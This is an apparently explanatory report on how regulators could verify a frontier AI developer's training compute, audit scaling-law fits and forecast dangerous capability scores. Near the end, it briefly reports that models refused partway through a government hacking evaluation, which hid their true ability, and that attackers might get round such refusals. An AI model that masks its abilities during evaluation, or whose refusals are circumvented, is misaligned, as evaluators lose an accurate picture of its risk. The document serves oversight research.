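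Power records are harder to falsify because the electricity supplier has its own meter. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the cluster uses about 520 gigawatt-hours in 145 days and 720 in 200 days, a difference that would be obvious on a bill. The bill shows that the chips were in use, but not what they were used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that patterns in power use may help to distinguish training from serving customers. This could be harder during reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, as it does when serving customers.

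Erben and colleagues also propose estimating a finished model's compute from its test scores, and investigating models whose scores seem too high for the compute reported. This may work for spot checks, but it is circular if the reviewer wants to use that estimate to test a prediction of the scores. An employee who knows the real figures is probably more useful, and the AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches.

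### Verifying a run from its chips and checkpoints

Researchers have designed stronger checks that would let an inspector confirm what a set of chips trained, but no regulator uses them yet for frontier models.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that software built into every AI chip save a fingerprint, at random moments, of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, containing its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would use an international register of chip owners to find out which chips exist. They would then examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a transcript that explains each fingerprint.

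Inspectors would need to examine few chips to find hidden training. Shavit assumes that a chip records one fingerprint every ten days on average, so a chip that trains for 30 days has a 95% chance of recording at least one. If a hidden run used 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips for that long, inspectors would have to examine about 240 chips for a 90% chance of finding it. On the hypothetical developer's chips, such a run would amount to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fraction of 1% of the plan. If the hidden training used every chip, inspecting one would probably be enough.

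Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and an owner with unlimited access to a chip may tamper with it, so Shavit wants physical inspections. The software can't easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Above all, the inspector needs to know that the transcript is genuine.

An earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, can test a developer's training record. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result matches the later one. But *SciCheck* (2026) notes that later researchers found ways to forge records that pass this check for less than honest training costs. The problem is even harder for a regulator, because a developer hiding a dangerous run might be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training.

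*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two defences. The developer must derive the order of its training data from a cryptographic fingerprint of that data, so changing a single item would scramble the whole order. The verifier also tests a checkpoint on the data that supposedly produced it. A model does slightly better on data it has just seen, so if the checkpoint shows no such improvement, the developer probably skipped that data or made up the checkpoint.

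Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. By the formula above, its training took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 150 million times less than the 10²⁷ FLOP of the planned run. The new tests added 1.3% to the compute used for training. At that rate, verifying the hypothetical run would take 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

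The memory test detects when a developer trained on less data than it claims, but not when it trained on more, because the verifier doesn't know what the extra data was. To detect extra data, the verifier has to repeat segments of the training. In the experiments, this revealed even a 5% addition of computer code to a single segment, but the verifier has to choose the right segment. If a developer spread its extra training over a tenth of the segments, repeating 22 at random would give a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to only a few segments could escape detection. Their protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which matters much more now than it did in 2023, because the data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

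Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because computers round their results, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so they round differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how these small discrepancies can build up over a run and produce a different model. A verifier can allow some tolerance, which leaves a dishonest developer some room to cheat, or the developer can make every chip calculate in the same way. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *OPEN-1B*, so anyone can repeat any step of their model's pre-training on an ordinary computer and get a bit-for-bit identical result. However, the model has only 1.6 billion parameters, and *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as hard to deploy in training that developers have optimised for speed.

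In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) instead have the developer's system fingerprint the model at every update and repeat a random selection of updates. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer. The same overhead would add about four weeks to the hypothetical run. The fast version also relies on the developer being unable to forge or alter disguised software running on its own machines, which is a strong assumption to make about a leading AI company.

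A cryptographic proof could confirm that a calculation was correct without repeating it or revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs about a finished model's answers, and still at the prototype stage. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, but the planned model has 200,000 times as many.

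All these methods verify only training that the inspector knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, explicitly leaves aside undeclared chips, so a complete system would still need the inventory.

A reviewer deciding whether to approve a run can't inspect its checkpoints, because none exist yet. But the previous model has checkpoints, and its reported 10²⁶ FLOP is the baseline for the forecast. The dangerous error here is overstating that figure. If the previous model really used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the planned run would be a twentyfold increase instead of tenfold, and the earlier score of 20% would have come from half as much compute as the developer claims. Choi and colleagues' memory test is designed to catch that kind of exaggeration, at least in pre-training, and it takes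 less compute than the rest of their method. The reviewer could try it before deciding, if the developer has kept the checkpoints and a record of the data order.

### The allowance for undercounting

Suppose the developer says it booked the chips for 200 days because it needs 12 days to install and test them and wants to keep the rest of the surplus in reserve for restarts. The reviewer can confirm the 12 days from the contract, but can't confirm in advance that the reserve will go unused. In the remaining 188 days, the chips could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the reviewer multiplies the planned compute by 1.3. The Commission's 30% tolerance gives the same factor.

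The 30% allowance covers work that the developer miscounts or fails to count. It doesn't cover an open change of plan, for which the developer has to file again, better training methods, which raise effective compute without adding any FLOP, or a large error in the baseline. If the developer had overstated the previous model's compute and understated the planned model's, each by 30% of the reported figure, the planned model would really use almost 19 times the previous model's compute. So the factor of 1.3 is enough only if the reviewer has checked the previous model's records and found that the developer counted compute the same way for both models. In that case the reviewer tests the rest of the forecast at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 13 times the previous model's compute.

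## Checking the scaling law for training loss

After settling on a figure for compute, the reviewer checks the developer's prediction of training loss, which comes from a scaling law fitted to smaller models. The reviewer has to find out whether another competent person, given the same models, would have predicted a different loss.

### The formula

The most widely used law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), a team at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

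L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The developer estimates E, A, B, α and β from data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly it shrinks as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts A/N^α to about 45% of its former size.

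The constants hold only for one body of text, one way of splitting it into tokens and one training recipe, so each developer has to fit its own. For example, the large K2-Horizon model's loss of 0.88 is about half the lowest loss possible for any model under Hoffmann's constants.

### How a developer fits it

The developer first trains a model ladder. A common design sets several compute budgets and trains models of different sizes at each one, giving the smaller models more text. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes a public example, Delphi, from the open research project Marin. Its 81 small runs cover seven budgets, from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Model sizes need to vary within each budget because if every model had 20 tokens per parameter, N and D would rise together and the fit couldn't separate their effects. The planned model in the hypothetical filing has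 about 40 tokens per parameter, so its ladder should include some runs near that ratio.

The developer then measures each model's final loss, preferably on text held back from training, and chooses how to score candidate curves. Any set of five constants gives a predicted loss for every run. The fitting program combines the differences between predicted and measured losses into a single number, called the fitting error here to distinguish it from the model's own loss. Hoffmann's team compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so that a 1% miss counts equally at a loss of 4 and a loss of 2. They also used the Huber function, which counts misses below about 0.1% by their square and larger ones only in proportion to their size. This gives a single bad run less influence on the curve than squaring every miss would.

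Because no equation gives the best constants directly, the program starts from a guess and adjusts it until the fitting error stops falling. Other constants may still fit much better, so Hoffmann's procedure starts from 4,500 different guesses and keeps the best result. The developer then puts the planned N and D into the formula.

### Two laws that disagreed

Hoffmann's law replaced an earlier one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) studied models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In one of its fits, the best model size rose with compute to the power of 0.88, so a developer with ten times the compute would build a model 7.6 times larger and train it on only about 1.3 times as much text. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times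 the compute. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on that principle, with 20 tokens per parameter, and people now call Hoffmann's law the Chinchilla law.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and traced the disagreement to three choices. Kaplan's team had left the model's last layer out of the count, which matters most in small models, where it is a large share of the whole. They had raised the learning rate slowly over about the first 1.6 billion tokens for every model, though a small model may have finished much of its training by then. They had also used the same batch size (the amount of text per adjustment) for every model. When Porian and colleagues corrected all three, their results agreed with Hoffmann's. The way the learning rate fell later in training,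 which Hoffmann's team had suspected as the cause, turned out not to be essential.

Each of these choices affected small models more than large ones, which changed the slope of the curve. A reviewer could not have noticed this from a table of sizes and losses without also seeing the training recipe for each run.

### What went wrong with the Chinchilla constants

Hoffmann's constants had a problem too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked them in *Chinchilla Scaling* without the raw data. They reconstructed 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, set aside five extreme ones and refitted the formula. The table applies each set of constants to the planned model, with 2 × 10¹² parameters and 8.3 × 10¹³ tokens. The last row compares the planned model with one that has the same number of tokens per parameter and a tenth of the compute.

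| | Published (rounded) | Published (unrounded) | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss | 1.769 | 1.765 | 1.859 |
| Reducible part | 0.079 | 0.072 | 0.042 |
| Fall in loss from ten times the compute | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.021 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults. The paper reported β as 0.28, rounded from 0.2849, which inflates the data term by 13% at 10¹¹ tokens and by 17% at the planned model's size. The fitting program also stopped too early, because it averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of adding it up, and the resulting numbers were small enough to meet its stopping condition. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed this, which matters because reading losses from colours is accurate only to about 0.01.

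A careful reader could have suspected a problem without any data. Hoffmann's team gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. Besiroglu estimated that a range that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500. The constants also implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, but the team's other two methods gave about 20, and they had trained Chinchilla at that ratio. In any filing, a reviewer can check whether an interval is too narrow for the number of runs and whether the law contradicts what the developer does.

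The last row of the table matters more to a capability forecast than the total, because the developer has already measured the previous model's loss and needs to predict only how much lower the next model's loss will be. The published constants give a predicted drop about 50% larger than the re-estimated constants do.

Small errors in loss also matter more than they appear to. Under the re-estimated constants, E makes up 98% of the planned model's loss, so the curve is nearly flat. If the real loss were 0.2% below the prediction, the model would match what the law predicts for 1.7 times the compute. At 1% below, it would match the prediction for 26 times the compute. By contrast, the 30% allowance for undercounted compute lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.002. An error that shifts every prediction equally does less harm, because it cancels out when the reviewer compares the planned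 model with the previous one.

These figures show how sensitive the method is. They are not a forecast for a real model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, because the largest fixed-budget runs in Hoffmann's study used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/300,000 of that amount.

### Choices that change the curve

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 described how the researchers had fitted the curve, and 17 supplied scores or checkpoints. Most didn't report any meaningful test of their law. An outsider usually can't redo such a fit, so a regulator has good reason to use its power to demand the data.

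The survey also refitted the Chinchilla formula to three sets of runs, changing one choice at a time, mainly to see how the recommended balance between model size and amount of training text changed. The balance shifted a great deal when the fit used only the survey's own models below about 100 million parameters, from a ladder that reached 1 billion. It also shifted when all sizes used the same learning rate instead of the best rate for each. In one of the three sets, leaving the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers) out of N produced a law that moved further from the original as models grew. The starting guesses for the fit also affected the result, but in no consistent direction. Approximating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens made no visible difference, so a reviewer can keep using that approximation.

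Some errors in model size are fairly harmless. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that three ways of determining the sizes of Hoffmann's models disagree by up to 15.2%, yet the main conclusions hardly change depending on the method. Random noise in the sizes has little effect, as does multiplying every size by the same factor. Adding a fixed amount to every size can change the result, as can a percentage error that grows with size. A reviewer short of time should therefore look first for errors whose percentage differs between small and large models.

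A popular shortcut is to fit a parabola to the losses at each compute budget and take its lowest point as the best model size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the real curve is usually lopsided, so the parabola's lowest point misses the best size even when the data contain no noise. On the trial runs for Meta's Llama 3, the shortcut overestimated the best amount of text by about 60% compared with a direct fit of the formula. They calculate that this error would waste 6.5% of the compute in a run the size of the largest Llama 3 model's. The wasted compute matters to the developer, but the error barely changes the loss. The reviewer can accept the shortcut if the filing also contains a direct fit, which the developer needs anyway because the parabolas don't give the whole formula.

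The choice of formula also affects the error. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that flexible statistical methods, including a small neural network, had almost half the error of the Chinchilla formula on runs from Hoffmann's own data that were kept out of the fit. These methods are harder to interpret, and they may not keep their advantage beyond the range of the data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted several formulas to runs that used less compute and tested them on 112 that used more. The Chinchilla formula missed by 3.47% on average for models with a near-optimal balance of size and text. A version that raises the sum of its last two terms to a further power missed by 0.60% over all the runs. In another test on Hoffmann's data, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted two formulas to models of up to 4 billion parameters and predicted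 the loss of 23 larger ones, with average errors of 1.34% and 0.79%. Close to the irreducible loss, even a 0.6% error is equivalent to several times the compute, though any of these errors would be excellent in most forecasting.

Mlodozeniec and Frei's result is the most worrying, because it applies even when the developer has made every other choice well. A curve with a high floor and a steep descent can look the same over the whole ladder as one with a low floor and a gentle descent, and separate from it only beyond the data. The researchers took four real ladders, ran the standard fitting procedure and searched for other curves that fitted at least as well. They then extended those curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme curves by a factor of 14 on one ladder and 146 on another. Even a factor of 14 is larger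 than the increase in compute from the hypothetical developer's previous model to its planned one.

Part of that spread arose because the standard procedure failed to find the best-fitting curve. Its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. A more thorough search helps, but not always enough. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the lowest fitting error but whose predictions differed by a factor of 75. They recommend reporting the predictions of all the near-best curves instead of picking one.

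### Forecasts that developers have tested on large runs

Scaling laws have nevertheless produced some very good forecasts, the best known of which is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It used a simpler formula in which loss depends only on compute, and fitted it to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

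OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It showed its results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close, and reported that GPT-4 had done worse than predicted on the easiest group. The trend reversed on another task, Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was a sensible decision when its outcome suggests the opposite. Earlier models had got worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 did well, so a forecast that extended the old trend would have been far too low.

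The GPT-4 forecast is good evidence that a model's loss can be predicted from much smaller training runs. But it's a poor template for a regulatory filing, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and compute secret, and outsiders can't refit the curve or see what the company left out.

Delphi is more useful, because its data are public. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team registered a forecast in advance that came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run, which used about 300 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Yet Delphi is also one of the four ladders on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found such different curves. These results can both be true, because Marin's team chose a curve that worked, but the ladder's data alone didn't determine which curve to choose.

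Marin's next forecast has been less accurate so far. The team extrapolated the loss of a model with 535 billion parameters from only four smaller runs and gave no interval. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) checked the scaling law against 14 checkpoints from the first 15% of training and found that it missed by 0.058 on average. The final loss may still be closer to the forecast. But a team that had made an excellent forecast made a much weaker one when it had fewer runs to fit, so a reviewer should assess the smaller runs behind each forecast and not only the developer's reputation.

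### The audit

The reviewer starts by collecting every run, checking the developer's list against the cluster logs for any that are missing. Suppose the filing lists 54 trial models of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, but the logs contain 60. Four of the missing runs stopped early because of hardware faults, and the reviewer can leave them out of the fit. The other two finished with unusually low losses, and the developer says it excluded them because they used a different learning rate. A company asking for permission has a motive to understate what its next model will do, and dropping its best large runs would do that by raising the predicted loss. The reviewer therefore fits the curve with and without those two runs, much as Besiroglu and colleagues checked whether their five extreme runs affected their verdict on the published constants.

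Next, the reviewer hides the largest runs and predicts them from the rest. The distance should be at least as long as in the real forecast, since success over a short distance is weak evidence about a long one. Hiding the hypothetical developer's previous model and fitting only the trial runs gives a distance of 100, a harder test than the real distance of 10. Suppose, for simplicity, that the developer's constants match Besiroglu's re-estimated ones. The curve then predicts a loss of 1.881 for the previous model. If the measured loss is 1.879, the prediction is off by about 0.1%, equivalent to roughly 20% more compute. The developer already knew the hidden runs' losses when it chose its method, so the reviewer should also run the test with a standard procedure that the developer had no part in choosing.

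The reviewer then puts the previous model back and repeats the fit many times, varying the formula, the starting guesses, how parameters are counted and how the smallest runs are treated. They also search for other curves whose fitting error is almost as low. Suppose the predictions for the planned model range from 1.855 to 1.864, around the developer's 1.859. Even this small difference in loss matters, because under the developer's law, reaching 1.855 would take twice the planned compute. The reviewer records that factor of two alongside the factor of 1.3 for undercounting.

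This spread measures how much reasonable fits disagree. It is not a 90% prediction interval, because all the fits could be wrong if the developer changes its recipe. The spread also leaves out random variation between training runs. Each point on a typical ladder comes from a single run, and the same model trained from a different random start would finish with a slightly different loss. The regulator can measure this variation by asking the developer to repeat a few of the small runs with different random starts, which takes little compute.

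The audit report should give the extrapolation distance beside the spread because, as Li and colleagues point out, researchers have no agreed limit on how far a scaling law can be extrapolated. The reviewer also has to check which models the distance is based on. The previous model belongs in the fit only if it used the same recipe as the planned one. If the developer has since changed the architecture or the data, the fit can include only the trial models made with the new recipe, and the distance rises from 10 to 1,000. The reviewer can then ask for one more trial model, at 10²⁵ FLOP, which would use 1% of the planned run's compute and cut the distance to 100. If the developer has to register its prediction for this model before training it, it can't adjust its method to fit the result.

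## Checking the step from loss to test scores and dangerous abilities

A regulator can use a predicted loss of 1.859 only after someone converts it into a test score and then judges what a model with that score could do.

### Two routes to a score

On the two-step route, the developer predicts the loss from the compute and then uses a second curve to predict the score from the loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula for the second curve:

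score = a × σ(b × (L − L₀)) + c

L is the loss, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The developer fits the other four numbers to results from small models. The lowest score on the curve is c (often the score from guessing), the highest is a + c, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and b sets the steepness. The formula follows Bhagia and colleagues (2024), who proposed forecasting test scores from a ladder of small models. Their curves fitted multiple-choice tests well. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the choice of loss is less obvious when the model has to write a program or produce an exact answer.

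The direct route relates the score to compute without using the loss. A simple version uses a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute. Converting the score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns this S-shaped curve into a straight line. In the hypothetical filing, the previous model's 20% has log-odds of −1.39 and the planned model's 40% has log-odds of −0.41, so the forecast implies a rise of 0.98 for ten times the compute. The 60% threshold has log-odds of +0.41. At the same slope, the model would reach it with about 6.7 times the planned compute, and this factor is the headroom.

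The reviewer can now convert the earlier allowances into scores. With the allowance for undercounting, which is 1.3 times the planned compute, the curve gives 43%. The two-step route also requires the factor of two from the loss audit. Together, the two factors give 50%, which is already above the developer's 90% interval.

The slope of 0.98 comes from the developer's own forecast, so the reviewer has to compare it with measured scores. Suppose the largest trial model, trained by the same recipe with 10²⁴ FLOP, solved 34 of 1,000 tasks, or 3.4%. A logistic curve through that score and the previous model's 20% does give 40% for the planned model, but other curves through the same two scores give different predictions. Krajewski and colleagues, for example, use −ln(score) = A/C^α, where C is compute and the developer fits A and α. The table shows what three curves predict for the planned model,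 and how the predictions would change if the trial model had solved only 10 tasks.

| Curve | Trial model scored 3.4% | Trial model scored 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic in the logarithm of compute | 40% | 55% |
| Krajewski and colleagues' formula | 33% | 39% |
| Logistic in loss | 30% | 37% |

The curve based on loss gives the lowest predictions because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. With only two measurements, nobody can tell which curve is right, so a cautious reviewer would use the highest prediction until more data rule it out.

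The difference between the columns also shows that a small test can make the forecast unreliable. Lowering the trial model's score from 3.4% to 1% makes the logistic curve steeper and raises the forecast for the planned model to 55%, or 60% with the allowance for undercounting. On a test of 100 tasks, that change in score is only two or three tasks. The reviewer should therefore ask for more tasks or repeated attempts on the small models, even if 100 tasks are enough for the large one.

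### How accurate score forecasts have been

Krajewski and colleagues tested both routes on 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted their direct formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the average error was 1.5 points for the direct formula and 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step route. The two-step curves often fitted the smaller runs better but predicted the larger ones worse, which the researchers attribute to the second step magnifying errors from the first. A close fit to smaller runs in a developer's filing is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is accurate.

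The two-step route can still work for short extrapolations. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted both steps to runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, then tested them on one model trained with eight times the compute of the largest run. That model's loss and benchmark score both fell on the predicted curves.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly forecasts get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the target grows. The study used Pythia, a public family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The researchers repeatedly hid the models that used the most compute, fitted a curve to the rest and predicted the score of the one that used the most. Forecasts on one benchmark,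 GSM8K, were useful only if the fit included a model within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. Within that range, the error settled at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the score, so a forecast of 40% means roughly 36% to 44%. When the model had 10,000 tries at each problem, the useful range shrank to about a factor of 30, which matters if an attacker can keep trying.

By this standard, the hypothetical forecast is within range if the previous model belongs in the fit. If a change in the training recipe rules that model out, the forecast needs the extra trial model at 10²⁵ FLOP.

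A good loss forecast doesn't guarantee a good score forecast, even for the same models. Marin's loss forecast for its largest Delphi model was almost exact, but the model's GSM8K score of 25.9% was harder to predict. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an ordinary logistic curve to the scores of the smaller Delphi models. Its prediction for the largest model was 12 points too low, even though the fit included a model with a tenth as much compute. The smaller models had scored so close to zero that their results hardly constrained the curve.

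Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) traced this problem using five model families and twelve benchmarks. A model gets a question right only if it gives the correct answer more probability than each of the wrong answers on offer. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 30%, but also raises one wrong answer from 10% to 35%. It now gets the question wrong, despite giving the correct answer more probability than before. Each step in converting probabilities to a final score weakens the connection with compute. A developer that forecasts a multiple-choice score should therefore file the probabilities of the wrong answers as well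 as the correct one.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are much more pessimistic than Krajewski and colleagues about predicting test scores. They re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to predict or showed no trend.

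The 39% from Lourie and colleagues measures how often scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, not how often forecasts came true. They counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, even though a logistic curve might have described it. They also included all 46 tasks, while Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks and fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a factor of 1,000, but the company had first set aside the hardest programming problems.

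Averages also make forecasting look easier. The 46 tasks came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024), which predicted the average score over many tasks accurately but found individual tasks much noisier. A regulator worried about hacking can't rely on an average that includes reading comprehension, but it could ask for several different hacking tests and average those.

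The training recipe explains much of the remaining disagreement. Krajewski and colleagues used the same recipe throughout and mixed code and mathematics into the training text. When they trained other models on web text alone, their formula still worked for eight general tasks, but scores for code and mathematics stayed near chance. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that used the same training text and benchmark of common-sense questions. Scores improved smoothly in one project but rose and fell in the other, which used different model designs and fewer answer choices. On one task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages also reversed which of two training datasets seemed better.

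These results support trusting a score forecast when the training recipe is fixed, the small models score clearly above chance and the extrapolation is short. The developer should also list every test it tried to forecast, including those where the method failed. Otherwise it could try 46 tests and report only one of the 18 where the method worked.

### Sudden gains

Some scores stay near zero for most of the ladder and then rise sharply. Researchers call the abilities behind them emergent, which usually means, following Jason Wei and colleagues in 2022, that smaller models lack the ability, larger ones have it, and extending the trend from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got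 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. With model size on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the first two scores would have been far too low for the third, while a logistic curve would have predicted about 99%.

The scoring rule can create part of such a jump even when the model improves steadily. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps, and the model must get all of them right, with the same chance of success at each. If that chance rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the chance of completing the break-in rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%.

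In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many reported jumps were artefacts of this kind. When they gave partial credit for almost-right answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. Berti and colleagues are not convinced, because partial credit can make a large error look small. If the correct sum is 9,724 and the model answers 2,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also cite experiments in which jumps persisted under finer scoring. In one, Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct answer, but performance still rose sharply only once the loss had fallen below a certain level.

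A reviewer doesn't need to settle this dispute. Finer scores are useful for extrapolation because they change before the final score does, but the developer then has to convert them into the final score, which is the one that matters. In the ten-step example, a one-point error in the forecast for each step (94% or 96% instead of 95%) changes the forecast final score from 60% to 54% or 66%.

Random variation in training may cause other jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to random values and retrained it, repeating this 80 times. With a particular mixture of training text, the results on a multiple-choice test fell into two groups, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. The groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. A model three times larger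 reliably reached the upper group. Much of the gain came from learning to answer in the required format, which is not a dangerous ability, but the researchers found the same split in small models learning to add. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar results for Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, which gained abilities suddenly and at random points in training.

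If dangerous abilities behave this way, a bell curve is the wrong way to describe the uncertainty. The developer's 90% interval, from 32% to 48%, could be correct while most of the remaining 10% of outcomes lay above the 60% threshold. The risk of crossing the threshold would then be nearly 1 in 10, instead of the 1 in 50,000 that a bell curve implies. Because a ladder with one run at each size can't reveal two groups of outcomes, the reviewer can look for them in the repeated small runs requested for the loss audit, provided the developer also tests each of those runs on the tasks in question.

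Fine-tuning can reveal an ability before a model shows it without fine-tuning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used practice material to fine-tune checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that had made little or no progress on four benchmarks. The more material they used, the weaker a checkpoint could be and still show progress. They extended this pattern back to almost no practice material to predict the loss at which a model would start to improve without fine-tuning, and checked the predictions on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

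On one benchmark, the method worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times the compute, but on another it worked only up to 1.9 times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, still puts the limit at four times, which is less than the hypothetical developer's tenfold increase. The method is also too coarse for this filing. Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the correct loss, but the losses of the previous and planned models differ by only about 0.02. They also warn that fine-tuning may reveal less about agents, which must combine many skills. If a fine-tuned small model succeeds, the reviewer has good reason to worry, but a failure gives little reassurance about a model trained with ten times the compute.

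### When the small models score zero

Scores on the hypothetical test can be extrapolated because the previous model scored 20% and the trial model 3.4%. On harder dangerous tasks, such as running a whole attack unaided, every existing model may score zero. A model that fails all 100 tasks in a test could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. More importantly, if every model scores zero, there is no trend to extrapolate.

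The reviewer should first check that scores of zero reflect a lack of ability. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. The paper also reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute underestimated models on a hacking test because the models refused to continue. A refusal is not evidence that a model lacks the ability, and an attacker might get round it, so the reviewer needs the full records of failed attempts to see why the model failed.

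If the zeros are real, the most promising substitute is to make the test easier in steps. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution, measured how scores rose with the amount of help, and fitted one curve relating scores to both compute and help. They then set the help to zero to predict a larger model's score on the original test. The median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves, on three benchmarks across the Delphi ladder and several released model families.

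In one forecast, the researchers used Delphi models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP model, which used 1,000 times the compute of the largest of them. They used a version of the method in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word the tested model wrote. The prediction was within 3 points of the actual score, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Repeated runs again reduced the error. The average error over different fits was 3.3 points with several copies of most models and 10.2 points with only the original copy of each.

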